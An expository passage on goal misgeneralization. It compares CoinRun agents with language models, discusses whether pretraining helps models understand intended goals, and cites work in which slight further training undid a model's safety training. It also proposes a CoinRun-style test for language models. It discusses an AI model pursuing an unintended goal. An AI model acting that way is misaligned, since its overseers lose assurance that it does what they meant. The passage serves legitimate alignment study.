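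Language models have an advantage over the CoinRun agents, which learned only from the game. Nothing in the agents' training explained what a coin was or that the designers cared about it. Developers usually train a language model on a large part of the internet before training it to act. Some people argue that if developers then tell the model to follow instructions within ethical limits, it would be very strange for it not to understand what they meant, since so much of its other data bears on the question.

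One reply is based on GPT-2, an early language model. When people searched for the text that most strongly made it produce a given word, such as "girl" or "evil", they found strings that looked like nonsense, so the model's concepts might differ from ours in extreme cases. But these inputs were designed to be extreme, much like adversarial examples, and they may show a gap in the model's abilities rather than a wrong goal.

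A language model can also understand an instruction without acting on it, just as an image network's features can contain a processing trace that doesn't affect its answers. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite research in which a little further training undid a language model's safety training, which suggests such training changes the model only superficially. A closer equivalent of CoinRun would be to tell a language model to collect the coin, train it on levels where the coin is always on the right, and then move the coin.
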